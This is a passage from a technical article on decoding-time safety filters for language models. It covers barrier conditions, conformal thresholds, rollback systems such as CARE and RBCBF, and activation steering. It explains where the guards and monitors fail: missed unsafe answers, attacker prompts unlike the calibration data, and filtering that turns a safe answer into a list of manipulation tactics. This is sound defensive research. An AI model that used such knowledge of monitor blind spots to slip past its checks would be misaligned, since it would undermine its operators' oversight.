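The measured gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies averaged 0.13 to 0.20, depending on the dataset and the part of the answer. A threshold of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean an 80% chance of safety, but it still separates safer prefixes from riskier ones if the distortion keeps them in the right order.

To save time, the filter first draws one candidate token and draws another 39 only if its estimate is below the threshold c. If no estimate falls below c, the answer is exactly what the unfiltered model would have written. The three reweighting and reward-guided methods in the comparison changed every answer.

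Einbinder and colleagues present this rule as a statistical test, but it is also the barrier condition with γ = 0. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) lists both a learned value function and Miyaoka and Inoue's filter as control-theoretic approaches to alignment.

### Accuracy at the start and end of an answer

Einbinder and colleagues tested the probe on partial text by dividing each answer into quarters and averaging the estimates within each quarter. The table compares the first and last quarters at a cut-off of 0.5. The second column shows the accuracy, calculated from the reported figures, of a classifier that labels every answer safe.

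| Dataset | Always "safe" | Accuracy, first quarter | Accuracy, last quarter | Unsafe answers caught, first quarter | Unsafe answers caught, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 87% | 93% | 93% | 70% | 69% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 81% | 93% | 93% | 78% | 76% |
| BeaverTails | 89% | 93% | 94% | 53% | 59% |

The probe is about as accurate in the first quarter of an answer as in the last. This helps a filter, which has to act early. The prompt and the opening words probably contain most of what the probe can detect, since an answer that begins with a refusal usually ends safely.

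The results for the last quarter are more worrying, because the probe still misses between 24% and 41% of the unsafe answers at this cut-off. Little of the answer remains to be written by then, so an exact value function would be close to 0 or 1 for most texts. Many of the probe's errors therefore come from failing to recognize what the judge considers harmful, not from the difficulty of predicting the rest of the answer. More training on fragments wouldn't necessarily fix these errors.

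### Setting the threshold with safe answers

The bound on unnecessary interventions holds for an exact value function but not for an estimate. Einbinder and colleagues replace it with conformal risk control, which chooses a threshold from examples and works even if the probe is poor.

They collect n answers that the unfiltered model wrote and the judge rated safe, and record the lowest estimate along each one. A threshold above that lowest estimate would have disturbed the answer. The operator chooses α, the largest acceptable chance of disturbing a safe answer, and the procedure picks the highest threshold that disturbs at most ⌊(n + 1)α⌋ − 1 of the examples. (⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This α is unrelated to the one in the barrier condition.)

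For example, suppose nine safe answers have lowest estimates of 0.12, 0.31, 0.45, 0.58, 0.66, 0.74, 0.81, 0.88 and 0.93, and α is 0.3. The threshold is allowed to disturb two of them, so it is set at 0.45. The lowest estimate of a tenth safe answer from the same source falls below 0.45 only if it ranks among the bottom three of the ten. Every rank is equally likely, so the probability is 3 in 10, which equals α.

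The guarantee does not depend on the probe's accuracy. Even a probe that produced random numbers would satisfy it, although the threshold would be useless. The guarantee limits how much safe answers are damaged, but it does not limit unsafe answers. It also assumes that new prompts resemble the calibration prompts, and an attacker has no reason to use similar prompts.

### The price of a safer threshold

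The next table shows results for two datasets with up to 40 candidates per token. A fallback occurs when all the candidates fail and the filter takes the one with the highest estimate. The judge rated 84% of unfiltered answers harmless on HH-RLHF and 86% on BeaverTails.

| α | HH-RLHF, harmless | HH-RLHF, fallback | BeaverTails, harmless | BeaverTails, fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83% | 0.5% | 86.5% | 0% |
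| 0.25 | 89.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% | 3% |
| 0.45 | 93.5% | 4.5% | 90% | 5.5% |
| 0.65 | 96% | 9.5% | 92.5% | 4% |
| 0.85 | 96% | 68% | 95% | 7.5% |

(The standard errors match a yes-or-no count over 200 answers, so the fallback rate is probably the share of answers that needed the fallback at least once.)

Allowing the filter to disturb only 5% of safe answers does not visibly improve safety. On BeaverTails, even allowing 25% does not. The guarantee holds, but a useful improvement in safety requires a value of α at which the filter disturbs a large share of answers that were already safe.

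At comparable levels of safety, the filter's answers stayed closer in meaning to the originals than those of the competing methods. The evidence on helpfulness is weaker. In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Einbinder and colleagues tested one language model and claimed the best trade-off between safety and helpfulness at every setting. In the revised version, they added two models and described the trade-off as comparable to the competitors' and better in some cases. The helpfulness judge also counts refusing a harmful request as unhelpful, so the safety and helpfulness scores partly conflict by design on such requests.

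Intervening can also make an answer worse. Three of the six published examples show a safe original answer and an unsafe filtered one, which couldn't happen with exact values. In one, a user asks how to manipulate other people. The original answer discourages it, while the filtered answer opens with a promise to explain how to prevent manipulation but then lists manipulation tactics.

Another limitation is that drawing more candidates didn't reduce how often the filter used its fallback. On HH-RLHF with α = 0.85, it used the fallback in 70% of answers with ten candidates per token and in 71.5% with 80. Either no acceptable next token existed, or the acceptable ones were so improbable that 80 draws didn't find them. (The filter draws with replacement, so when a few tokens have most of the probability, they may make up most of the 80 candidates.) In either case, the remedy is to change earlier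 text.

### Deleting text before anyone reads it

A decoder can delete its last 40 tokens, restore the computations it had saved up to that point and continue as if those tokens had never existed, if no user has read them and no program has acted on them. A car can't undo a collision or return to the exact state it was in half a second ago.

Rollback makes feasibility much easier to achieve, because a decoder that reaches a dead end can still succeed if an earlier prefix within rollback range has another continuation that works. The invariance proof still applies if every step that remains in the text satisfies the barrier condition, because the proof does not depend on deleted attempts.

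The length of the rollback also affects which texts the decoder favours. In the earlier example of three random digits, restarting from the first digit after every failure changes the model's distribution as little as possible, while going back only one digit gives the same result as masking.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, built a rollback system around a short delay. It works as follows:

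1. The decoder withholds the latest b tokens from the user and displays everything before them.
2. After every b/2 new tokens, a guard model, which is a separate safety classifier, rates the prompt and the whole answer so far as safe or unsafe.
3. If the verdict is unsafe, the decoder deletes the b withheld tokens.
4. The decoder uses some corrective method to write b new tokens, and the guard checks again. This repeats until the text passes or the decoder has made N attempts.

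CARE resembles a barrier filter but doesn't enforce a barrier condition. Its guard only labels text safe or unsafe, so CARE has no graded score whose decrease it could limit. If safe text scores 1 and unsafe text scores −1, a barrier condition with any γ from 0 to 1 requires a safe state to be followed by another safe state. CARE checks this rule only at intervals and stops trying to satisfy it after N attempts. An operator could guarantee that displayed text passes the guard by ending the answer at the last approved token whenever all attempts fail.

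### Why retrying often fails

Hu and colleagues tested CARE on BeaverTails with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a withheld buffer of 40 tokens and up to five attempts. They counted harmful answers with the HarmBench classifier. Quality is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the method's answer to its own. The average wait is measured in tokens and includes the user's waits both at the start and after each rollback.

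| Method | Harmful answers | Quality | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 12.3% | – | – |
| Contrastive decoding on every token | 6.6% | 0.01 | – |
| ARGS on every token | 11.6% | 53.1 | – |
| Rollback with ordinary resampling | 10.1% | 58.3 | 66.2 |
| Rollback with contrastive decoding | 4.6% | 49.6 | 57.7 |
| Rollback with ARGS | 6.6% | 56.2 | 61.1 |
| Rollback with self-criticism | 4.5% | 56.0 | 57.1 |

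Contrastive decoding subtracts the logits of a model prompted to write harmful text, much as DExperts does. ARGS adds a reward to each candidate token's score. Applying strong contrastive decoding to every token ruined the writing, but applying it only after a rollback preserved most of the quality and blocked more harmful answers.

Rollback with ordinary resampling only reduced harmful answers from 12.3% to 10.1%. One likely reason is that the decoder didn't go back far enough. If the unmodified model would finish safely from the rollback point with probability V, then N independent retries all fail with probability (1 − V)ᴺ. For five retries, this is 3% when V = 0.5 but 77% when V = 0.05. If the guard missed some harmful answers, that would also make the reduction smaller.

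The self-criticism method changes the state as well as the next few tokens. The model writes a brief criticism of its deleted text, starting with an apology, and the decoder inserts this into the answer. The model then generates the rest of the answer from a prefix that includes the criticism. The apology alone reduced harmful answers to 6.1%, and a self-criticism without the prescribed apology reduced them to 5.8%. As a side effect, users see an apology for text they never read.

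Hu and colleagues also compared longer buffers with more retries. With a 20-token buffer, more attempts lowered the rate of harmful answers at first, but the rate soon levelled off at around 4.5%, even with up to 28 attempts. With one attempt and longer buffers, the rate fell to about 1% at an average wait of 120 tokens. This would be expected if answers start to turn harmful well before the guard detects it. If the guard needs 60 tokens to detect a harmful turn, a 40-token buffer has already released the beginning of it, and retries can't retract that text.

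The 1% result came with an average wait of 120 tokens. The wait is the buffer length multiplied by one plus the number of interventions, and the longest buffer was 60 tokens, so the decoder intervened at least once per answer on average. Yet only about one in eight unmodified answers was harmful. Either the decoder intervened many times in a few answers or the guard often interrupted harmless ones. Quality also declined as the buffer grew.

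A variant that uses less compute rolls back once and then applies the corrective method to the rest of the answer without further checks. With the strongest contrastive decoding, it reduced harmful answers to 3.5%, compared with 4.6% for the full system, but quality fell from 49.6 to 45.4. At lower strengths, it was slightly less safe than the full system.

### Going back by a claim

*C-SafeGen* (2026), first presented at NeurIPS 2025, rolls back by claim rather than by a fixed number of tokens. It divides an answer into claims, a guard model scores them as the answer streams, and the decoder revises any claim that scores as too risky. This partly avoids the problem with fragments, because a complete claim asserts something a classifier can judge, unlike a fragment such as "It is a".

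The guard scores several categories of content, some of which the operator permits. The decoder goes back unless the lowest score among the permitted categories exceeds the highest score among the others by more than a margin m. With two categories, safe and unsafe, whose scores add up to 1, m = 0.6 means the decoder goes back whenever the safe score is 0.8 or less.

The paper describes m = 1 as strict enforcement and m = 0 as ordinary greedy decoding, but the formula doesn't quite match this description. Setting m = 1 would reject every claim, because the difference between two such scores cannot exceed 1, and setting m = 0 still rejects claims with a safe score of 0.5 or less. In both cases, the rule compares each new score with a fixed level and doesn't account for how far the score has fallen. It is therefore similar to a barrier condition with γ = 0 and has no decay factor.

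*C-SafeGen* also provides a certificate, an upper bound on the system's rate of unsafe output that holds with high probability. A simpler calculation illustrates what such a bound means. Suppose an operator runs a fixed system on 1,000 randomly chosen prompts and finds that 2% of the answers are unsafe. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on sampling error, then gives 95% confidence that the true rate is at most

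0.02 + √(ln 20 / 2000) ≈ 0.059

A barrier proof covers every text the filter produces, but it guarantees only the text's score. A certificate of this kind is based directly on answers labelled unsafe, but it covers only the average over prompts like those in the sample. A version for prompts that arrive one after another can bring the risk down to any chosen level, but only in the long run, so neither version guarantees that the next answer is safe.

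### Finding the point where the answer went wrong

CARE always deletes the same number of tokens. *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026), a study of rollback in code generation, treats whether to roll back and where to roll back to as separate decisions. The system runs or analyses the code to find out whether something is wrong. If the first location it chooses doesn't work, it goes back to the statement containing the token the model was least certain about.

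Safety has no equivalent of a failing test that points to a line of code. An exact value function would supply one, however. Let V(k) be the value after k tokens. If the finished text is unsafe, its value is zero, so the falls along the way, minus any rises, add up to the value of the prompt:

V(0) = Σₖ [V(k − 1) − V(k)]

Each token's fall is its contribution to the unsafe ending. For a prompt with a value of 0.95 and a six-token answer, the calculation might look like this:

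| Token | Value after the token | Fall | Chance of another unsafe ending if the model restarts before this token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 65% |
| 6 | 0 | 0.30 | 70% |

A classifier that recognizes harm only in the finished text flags the answer at token 6. Deleting just that token leaves a 70% chance of another unsafe ending. Restarting before token 3, where the largest fall occurred, reduces the chance to 10%. Deleting the whole answer reduces it only slightly further, to 5%, and discards two harmless tokens.

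*RBCBF*, presented at ICML 2026, uses a similar idea, but only its abstract appears to be publicly available. The abstract describes an unsafe ending as the result of risk that builds up along the text. The method looks for the prefixes that contributed most and chooses its rollback point from among them. The abstract doesn't explain how the method measures or adds up the risk, so the table above illustrates the principle, not RBCBF's own calculation.

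Tan, Dong and colleagues also track risk over the whole sequence in *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*. They are mainly concerned about defences that reject too much harmless content. Accumulating risk could help, because a single alarming word in a harmless answer need not trigger an intervention if the surrounding text carries little risk.

After going back, RBCBF changes the next-token distribution to satisfy several rules at once. This step should matter a great deal, since CARE achieved little when it went back and resampled from the original distribution. (With greedy decoding, the model would simply write the same text again.) The abstract doesn't specify the correction. If each rule sets a minimum for its own average score, the smallest change in KL divergence is

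Q(t) ∝ P(t) exp( Σⱼ λⱼ hⱼ(x ⊕ t) )

with one score hⱼ and one strength λⱼ for each rule, and λⱼ = 0 for any rule that doesn't need enforcing. If the rules instead apply to every token, the decoder masks each token that breaks any of them. RBCBF may do neither, because the abstract calls its correction "invasive", whereas a safety filter in the usual sense makes the smallest change that works.

In tests with jailbreak-style prompts, RBCBF reportedly produced fewer harmful answers than earlier rollback methods and other decoding-time defences, and substantially reduced repeat violations. The abstract gives no rates for either result. The paper's title includes "barrier control", but the abstract contains no barrier inequality, so it is unclear whether RBCBF limits how fast a score may fall or only penalizes risky tokens.

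## Logits, tokens or activations as the control input

A barrier filter can change the logits, choose the token itself or edit the network's activations. Each of these changes the next-token distribution, so one formula covers them all. If the filter adds a number b(t) to the logit of each token t, then at a temperature of 1 the new distribution is

Q(t) ∝ P(t) exp(b(t))

At other temperatures, the filter has to add T · b(t) to get the same result, because softmax divides the logits by T. Only differences in bias between tokens matter, because renormalizing removes any constant added to every logit.

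Masking sets the bias b(t) to 0 for tokens that pass and −∞ for tokens that fail. Exponential reweighting sets b(t) = λ h(x ⊕ t). As λ grows, the probability concentrates on the token with the highest h, so always picking that token is the limit of reweighting. A filter that picks one token by a different rule in effect gives all the rest a bias of −∞.

### The biases an activation edit can produce

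Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe the last step of a network that chooses between classes as z = Aa + c, followed by softmax. Here a is the last layer's activation vector, and A and c contain trained weights. A language model's output layer has this form, with one row of A for each token. Adding a vector w to the activations therefore gives token t the bias

b(t) = A(t) · w

where A(t) is that token's row. The filter chooses w, but the rows are fixed, so it can't set each token's bias separately. Qwen2-1.5B has about 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary and only 1,536 numbers in its activation vector. Most combinations of biases are therefore out of reach.

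In the weather example, suppose the activation is a single number and the rows for "lovely", "cold" and "awful" are 1, 0 and −1. An edit of w = 3 adds 3 to the logit of "lovely" and subtracts 3 from that of "awful":

| Token | Original | Masking "awful" | Edit w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lovely | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.982 |
| cold | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.018 |
| awful | 0.09 | 0 | 0.0003 |

The edit nearly eliminates "awful" but also makes "cold" rare, although "cold" needed no correction. The KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.33, compared with 0.09 for masking.

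Changing several tokens' logits together can also be useful. If a harmful word and its misspelling have similar rows in the unembedding matrix, an edit that makes one less likely also makes the other less likely. A masking filter blocks both only if the classifier recognizes both.

BarrierSteer makes its edit at layer 20, so the remaining layers transform the edit before it reaches the output layer. The effect on the logits is roughly linear only for small edits. With the usual caching, the layers above 20 also keep using the edited vector when they process later tokens, whereas a logit bias affects later tokens only through the token it helped to select.

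### The choices side by side

| | Masking | Reweighting | Choosing a token | Editing activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task for the filter | Search the vocabulary | Score the candidates and set λ | Draw until a token passes | Find the nearest vector that satisfies an inequality |
| When a solution exists | At least one token passes | Always, unless the average score must reach a floor | At least one token passes | The score has a nonzero gradient and edits have no size limit |
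| Can rule out a token | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Access to the language model | Next-token probabilities | Next-token probabilities | Samples | Reading and changing a layer |
| Gradients | None | None | None | Of the barrier score, and for first-token control also of the network |
| Several constraints | A token must pass all of them | Scores add up and can offset each other | A token must pass all of them | One edit must satisfy all of them |

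"Can rule out a token" refers to tokens the classifier rates as unsafe. Choosing a different control input does not help with harm the classifier misses.

### Searching a vocabulary or projecting a vector

Miyaoka and Inoue's filter searches for 30 passing tokens and then draws one of them. A simpler procedure draws tokens from the original distribution until one passes. It selects each passing token t with probability P(t)/Z, where P(t) is the token's original probability and Z is the sum of P over all passing tokens. This is the minimum-change distribution from the 2025 theorem.

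This takes 1/Z draws on average. In the five-token example, that is 1.4 with γ = 0.4 and 20 with γ = 1. If the passing tokens have 90% of the probability, the average is 1.1, while the search for 30 tokens still needs at least 30 classifier runs. The published filter's high number of runs therefore comes mostly from combining the barrier condition with top-K sampling. An operator could truncate the distribution before drawing, but the remaining tokens might all fail.

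For an activation edit, the barrier condition is a linear inequality, so the edits that satisfy it form a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary). The correction formula projects the model's proposal onto the nearest point in that half-space.

The half-space contains a solution if the gradient isn't zero. If it is zero, no edit can change the score to first order. In that case, the algorithm of Singh and colleagues keeps the proposed input if it already satisfies the condition, and otherwise marks the certificate as unavailable without specifying how generation should continue.

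But a suitable vector can exist even when no suitable word does. After the earlier prefix about opening a neighbour's door, a masking filter rejects one token after another, so an operator can see the problem. An activation filter can still find a vector with a good score and pass it on, even if the remaining layers can't turn it into a sensible, harmless sentence. The size of the edit may be the only warning, so it is worth recording.

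### What access each method needs

Besides the next-token probabilities, masking needs only the classifier's scores, so the classifier can be a separate service.

Drawing until a token passes requires even less, since an operator only needs to request a continuation of a given prefix, check the result and request another if it fails. This would work with a hosted model that returns text without probabilities, if it accepts partly written answers. But each rejected draw could then require another request, so checking blocks of several tokens would be more practical.

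Activation methods must read and overwrite a layer while the model is running, which users of hosted models usually can't do. BarrierSteer needs gradients only of its small barrier networks. The filter of Singh and colleagues also needs derivatives of the attention and feedforward blocks, and a smooth substitute for any classifier without usable gradients.

The barriers are also specific to one model, because activation vectors from different models have different sizes and meanings. Tran and colleagues report that collecting the hidden states took between 15 minutes and an hour per training run, depending on the model, and training the barriers took another 2 to 10 minutes. This is quick for a developer with the right hardware and labelled answers, but it has to be repeated for every new model. A text classifier such as the RoBERTa sentiment model can rate any model's output without retraining.

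### When constraints conflict

With masking, each constraint removes some tokens, and the total probability removed is at most the sum of what each would remove alone. Ten constraints that each remove 5% of the probability therefore leave at least half of it, but twenty could remove all of it.

If no token passes every constraint, the operator needs a rule for which constraint to relax. A sensible rule would relax a preference about tone before a prohibition on dangerous instructions. Masking makes this easy because the filter can identify which constraint each token failed.

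Reweighting never leaves an empty list of tokens, but it lets a high score on one criterion offset a low score on another. Suppose token A scores −0.3 for safety and 0.9 for tone, while token B scores 0.2 for both. With λ = 2 for each score, A's bias is 1.2 and B's is 0.8, so reweighting raises the odds of A against B by 49%, even though A is the unsafe one. A large enough λ for safety would reverse this, but a larger difference in tone could reverse it again.

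With activations, two constraints conflict when their gradients point in nearly opposite directions. Suppose both gradients have length 1, the angle between them is θ, and both scores have to rise by s. To first order, the shortest edit that achieves this has length

s / cos(θ/2)

At 90 degrees, the required edit is 1.4 times as long as the edit needed for one constraint alone. At 170 degrees it is 11.5 times as long, and at 180 degrees no edit satisfies both constraints. In a space with 1,536 dimensions, two directions are unlikely to be exactly opposite, but nearly opposite directions could still require an edit large enough to damage the text.

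BarrierSteer's merged score reduces several constraints to one inequality, but the constraints can still conflict. The merged score's gradient is a weighted average of the individual gradients, with the largest weights on the lowest scores. If two constraints have opposite gradients and are equally violated, the average is zero and the correction formula fails. If one is violated more, the edit raises its score and lowers the other score further.

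This could happen with one barrier against dangerous instructions and another against unnecessary refusals, since refusing is often the easiest way to satisfy the safety barrier. Tran and colleagues combined 14 barriers, all against types of harm, so their experiment didn't include constraints with such different aims.

### Counting classifier runs

The amount of compute the masking filter needs depends on how many candidates it checks. For a 30-token text, the 2024 filter with α = 0.8 (γ = 0.2) accepted 900 candidates and rejected about 138, so it ran the classifier about 1,038 times, or about 35 times per generated token.

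The table extends this count to Miyaoka and Inoue's 2025 results, again assuming that every text ran to 30 tokens. The extra time is the time per token minus the unfiltered model's 114 milliseconds.

| Test | Rejected per text | Runs per token | Extra time per token | Extra time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, γ = 0.2 | 138 | 35 | – | – |
| 2025, γ = 0.2 | 299 | 40 | 21 ms | 0.5 ms |
| 2025, γ = 0.8 | 575 | 49 | 26 ms | 0.5 ms |
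| 2025, γ = 1 | about 10,500 | 380 | 434 ms | 1.1 ms |

Half a millisecond is very little time for a classifier to read the whole text, so the code probably checks many candidates in parallel.

The tests use short texts, so they don't show how quickly the classifier's computation grows with length. RoBERTa uses context from both directions, so adding a token can change its representation of every earlier one, and it has to process the whole text again for each candidate. At 35 runs per token, the classifier processes about 16,000 tokens in total for a 30-token answer, excluding the prompt, and about 4.4 million for a 500-token answer. That is about 270 times as many for an answer 17 times as long. A scorer that reads only from left to right could save its earlier results and avoid most of this work.

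BarrierSteer avoids rereading the text because its barriers take as input a vector that the language model has already computed. Published times for one correction range from 2.4 to about 6 milliseconds. In the faster measurement, evaluating the four barriers and their gradients took 2.2 milliseconds and computing the correction took 0.14. Solving the full quadratic program instead raised the total to 34 milliseconds.

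Tran and colleagues attribute their speed advantage over SaP, the earlier method that enforces linear constraints on activations, to replacing its repeated optimization with a formula. Their measurements only partly support this. SaP took 191 milliseconds with 100 optimization steps and 140 with one, so each additional step added only about half a millisecond. Most of SaP's time must come from something else, such as its larger internal representation or its implementation.

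Adding constraints also takes less computation with activation methods. In the merged version, each extra barrier added about 0.14 milliseconds per corrected token. A text filter with separate classifiers may have to run all of them on every candidate, although it can stop checking a candidate after the first failure. One classifier with several outputs would avoid processing the same text repeatedly.

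Singh and colleagues estimate that each update would take a small constant multiple of the computation needed to evaluate the transformer's dynamics once, but they report no measured times. Since a pass through the network involves many updates, even a small multiple would add up to several times the model's normal computation.

### Words split across tokens

Tokens often end in the middle of a word, so a token-level filter has to score text that ends in an unfinished word. Suppose the vocabulary splits "unforgettable" into "un", "forget" and "table". The prefix "The evening was" scores 0.5, adding "un" lowers the score to 0.1, and the complete word would raise it to 0.9. With a decay factor of γ = 0.4, the floor is 0.2, so the filter rejects "un" and the model can't write "unforgettable" from these tokens. With γ = 0, "un" passes. A higher decay factor makes the filter more sensitive to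 scoring errors on word fragments, even when it doesn't make the finished text safer.

A different split of the same word might pass the filter. If "unfor" scores 0.35, the filter allows it and then allows "gettable". Both splits produce the same text, but the language model may give this unusual one a very low probability. So whether a word can appear depends partly on how the tokenizer splits it.

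The opposite error can leave a word unfinished. If the classifier labels "un" harmless but "unpleasant" harmful, the filter accepts "un" and then rejects "pleasant". Without rollback, the model has to continue from "un" with a less likely token. One of Miyaoka and Inoue's samples contains "detracto's", which may have formed in a similar way if the filter accepted "detract", rejected "ors" and then accepted "o" and "'s". They don't explain the broken words, and checking this explanation would require a record of the tokens the filter rejected.

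The classifier also splits the text again using its own vocabulary, and it may split an unfinished word quite differently from the finished one. In vocabularies built from bytes, an emoji can take several tokens, and the classifier receives an incomplete character until the last token is generated. A filter for positive tone could therefore reject a smiling-face emoji before it is complete.

Checking only complete words could reduce these errors, but the language model would need extra runs to finish each candidate word before the classifier rated it. Miyaoka and Inoue's blocks of three tokens don't solve the problem, because a block can also end partway through a word.

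Activation barriers are less exposed to this problem because they don't retokenize the text, and their training data include mid-word states labelled according to the complete answer.

### Comparisons on one model

A direct comparison would test all three control inputs on the same model, prompts and safety labels. Tran and colleagues compared BarrierSteer with prompt reminders, additional training and other activation methods on four models, but they didn't include a filter on tokens or logits. Einbinder and colleagues compared a hard threshold on tokens with reweighting, and Hu and colleagues compared reweighting with and without rollback. Neither of these two comparisons included a barrier on activations.

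Tran and colleagues criticize Miyaoka and Inoue's filter because it relies on constrained optimization during decoding, which can be slow. However, the solution to that optimization problem is masking, so the filter only has to check tokens and renormalize. For γ below 1, the filter increased the time per token by 18% to 24%, while BarrierSteer increased the time for complete answers by 12%. These percentages come from models of very different sizes, with 8 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, so they don't establish which filter would be faster on the same model.

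Safety comparisons would need equal conditions too, not just speed comparisons. BarrierSteer's harm rates come from greedy decoding, which leaves out the risk of sampling an unsafe token, while Miyaoka and Inoue sampled at a temperature of 1. A fair test would sample from every filtered model and adjust each filter until all the models refused the same share of harmless prompts. The remaining differences in harm, writing quality and time would then depend more on the choice of control input.
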